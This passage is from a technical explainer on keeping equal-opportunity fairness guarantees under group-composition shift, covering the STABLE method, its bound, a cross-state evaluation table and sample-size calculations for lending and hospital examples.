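The first is the shift for which Asiaee and Aryan shrink the weights in their other paper. For the second, let s be group 1's share of the positives. The true positive rate over the whole population is then

$$T(s) = T_0 + s\,(T_1 - T_0)$$

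The overall true positive rate T(s) is constant in s exactly when equal opportunity holds, and it varies by at most the gap between the groups' true positive rates. For a fixed classifier, that gap doesn't change under these shifts, so the guarantee adds that T(s) stays close to a level t chosen in advance.

The paper's method, STABLE, draws 30 group compositions, trains a classifier weighted for each, and finds the mixture of these classifiers with the lowest estimated loss whose overall rate stays near t. The weights depend only on group and label, so they remain moderate unless a group is tiny. If the compositions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the average squared distance from t is at most δ, then apart from sampling error

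$$|T(s) - t| \le \sqrt{\delta}\left(1 + \frac{|s-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

General robust optimisation, which guards against every distribution within some distance of the source, would give a much weaker guarantee. If half of the source belongs to each group, covering group shares from 10% to 90% requires a Kullback–Leibler distance of 0.37. Many distributions within that distance change P(X | A) or P(Y | A) in ways unrelated to group composition, and the guarantee depends on the worst of them.

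The lending example under label shift fits this framework. If the groups are equally large, B's share of the positives falls from a half to a quarter. P(Y) changes too, but true positive rates don't depend on it. Under covariate shift, the guarantee fails because B's own true positive rate changes.

The test on classifiers trained in California and used in 11 other states suggests how far real shifts go beyond composition. What STABLE stayed closest to in every state was the target level t, which is different from having the smallest gap between groups. These are the results for equal opportunity, with a training limit of 0.01 on the gap:

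| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest distance of overall rate from t |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| Constraint during training | 76.3% | 0.036 | 0.142 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.4% | 0.057 | 0.112 |
| STABLE | 76.5% | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Shifty | 64.0% | 0.003 | 0.605 |

If the composition alone had changed, STABLE's gap would have stayed below 0.01 and its overall rate within about 0.007 of t, ignoring sampling error. Both were well outside those limits. Under demographic parity, its average gap was 0.052, larger than the 0.040 from adjustment after training. According to the paper, the states' differences don't exactly follow its model. STABLE's guarantee therefore did not hold for the real states, though it still did well compared with the earlier methods.

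### How many target labels would be enough?

A few labels can distinguish the two explanations in the lending example. Approved borrowers from B repay 80% of the time under covariate shift and 44% under label shift, so of 15 such borrowers we would expect 12 to repay in the first case and about 7 in the second. If the lender rejects covariate shift when 8 or fewer repay, it would do so about 2% of the time when covariate shift holds and 83% of the time when label shift holds. The lender gets these labels in the ordinary course of business, though it has to wait for them.

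But passing this test doesn't show that covariate shift holds. Even if approved borrowers from B repay at exactly 80%, B's true positive rate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1, depending on how many refused applicants would have repaid. With dozens of covariates, the lender can compare actual repayments with its source model's predictions, overall and in subgroups. This comparison also misses errors among refused applicants, as well as errors that cancel out.

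To measure the gap directly, the lender has to approve a random sample of applicants regardless of x. It needs about 111 repayers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.63 at the 5% significance level. With base rates of 50% and 38%, getting that many repayers requires approving about 220 applicants from A and 290 from B. About 250 of them would be defaulters whom the lender would normally have refused.

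The hospital can label patients without changing its decisions by running a diagnostic test on everyone in a sample. If the true positive rates are 0.70 for the majority and 0.53 for the minority, the hospital would need to test about 3,400 randomly chosen target patients, because only 2% of patients are both ill and in the minority. Sampling equal numbers from each group would reduce this to about 1,300.
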